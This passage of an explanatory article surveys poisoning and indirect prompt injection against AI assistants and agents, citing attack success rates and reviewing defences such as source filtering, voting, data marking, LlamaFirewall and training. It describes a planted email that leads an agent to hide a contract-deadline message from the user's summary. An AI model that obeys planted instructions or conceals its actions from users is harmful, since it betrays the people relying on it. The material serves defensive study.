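Businesses also try to get their text retrieved and repeated, usually without forging anything, to make their brands or websites more visible in AI answers. This practice is called generative engine optimization (GEO), a name from a 2023 paper, or answer engine optimization. An industry has grown around it. Profound, which sells tools for this purpose, raised $96 million in February 2026, and the software company Sitecore reportedly paid $225 million for a rival, Scrunch, in June.

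Google says in its 2026 guide that optimizing for its AI search features is still ordinary search engine optimization. Some marketers doubt that the expensive tracking tools work, because the results are inconsistent. Such optimization can be harmless or even useful, as when a manufacturer publishes a clear answer to a common question. But many pages that all promote one product can have the same effect as planted passages, even if every sentence is true. The models Naphade tested were more easily swayed by one argument reworded several times than by several different arguments, so a company that places the same claim on many sites may gain more influence than the evidence justifies.

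### Instructions hidden in documents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The models worked as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In one scenario, a marketing email contained an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply did not reveal this to the user.

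All 13 models failed at least once. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. That is debatable, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a real attacker who can send many emails needs only one to work.

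Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 86% within ten attempts, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others.

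Newer models resist these attacks better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resists instructions that arrive directly in the chat better than those that arrive through tools and outside content.

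Other recent tests give higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across the models it tested, and no model refused in more than 1% of runs. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), planted instructions worked 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% on the much older GPT-4o and over 83% on three small open models. Sonnet 5 never followed instructions to override its task and rarely followed instructions to leak data, so most of its failures must come from other kinds of attack. GPT-4o followed override instructions in 30% of trials and instructions to falsify content in all of them. A model that resists obvious commands may therefore still follow subtler ones.

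### Filtering the sources

The most direct defence is to limit who can add documents to the collection. If only the personnel department can publish leave policies and the assistant searches nothing else, an outsider has to break into the department's system to plant a document. This works against both false content and hidden instructions, but an assistant that searches the open web would have to give up most of the web to use it.

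In the health study, GPT-4.1 went from almost always wrong to always right when most of the passages were accurate, which shows how much a good filter could achieve. But Amirshahi and colleagues sorted the documents using labels that a real filter wouldn't have. Zou and colleagues tried several automatic defences, including paraphrasing and a check for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and judged them insufficient. Fluent false passages are hard to tell from true ones. Filtering the collection also can't catch passages that someone alters after the search, as in Fasolino's experiment, although the software could detect such changes by comparing each passage with a stored copy.

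### Answering from each passage separately

A system can also run the model on each passage separately and take a vote among the answers. A planted passage then can't affect how the model reads the others, and it gets only one vote. Suppose a search returns 20 passages, five of them planted. If six genuine passages contain the right answer and the other genuine ones don't address the question, the right answer wins by six votes to five. If only four contain it, the planted answer wins. In the main experiment of Zou and colleagues, nearly all the retrieved passages were planted, so voting would not have helped.

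Voting also takes 20 model runs instead of one. Like RAG-Sequence, it can't combine passages or compare the dates on two leave policies. If the old policy is still in four files and the new one is in only one, the vote returns the old figure of 16 weeks, even without an attacker.

### Separating data from instructions

Developers can mark outside text in the prompt and tell the model to treat it only as data. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested one such defence, Spotlight, against attacks that tamper with the user's task. The attacks' success rate fell from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but didn't fall for Kimi K2.5. The markers are also tokens in the context, so the model still has to act on them correctly.

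Separate software can do more. Meta's LlamaFirewall uses one program to detect suspicious text and another to check whether an agent is still doing what the user asked. VentureBeat reports that together they cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks, from 17.6% to 1.75%. However, a fixed set of attacks doesn't test whether an attacker could study the defence and adapt to it. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have broken defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. In the graphical interface test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

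None of this helps against a forged leave policy, which contains no instruction to detect. Limiting what an assistant can do has a more predictable benefit, since an assistant that can't send emails can't leak a file by email, whatever instructions a document contains.

### Training

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in outside text. This training may have contributed to the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the figures don't isolate its effect. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

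Training a model to resist false content is harder, because the model must be able to tell that the content is false. It may be able to recognize a well-known medical myth, as the COVID-19 results suggest, but it can't recognize a forged leave policy, because the real figure changed after its training ended. The evidence that would expose the forgery, such as who uploaded the file and when, is usually not in the text, so the software has to record it and either check it or put it in the context.
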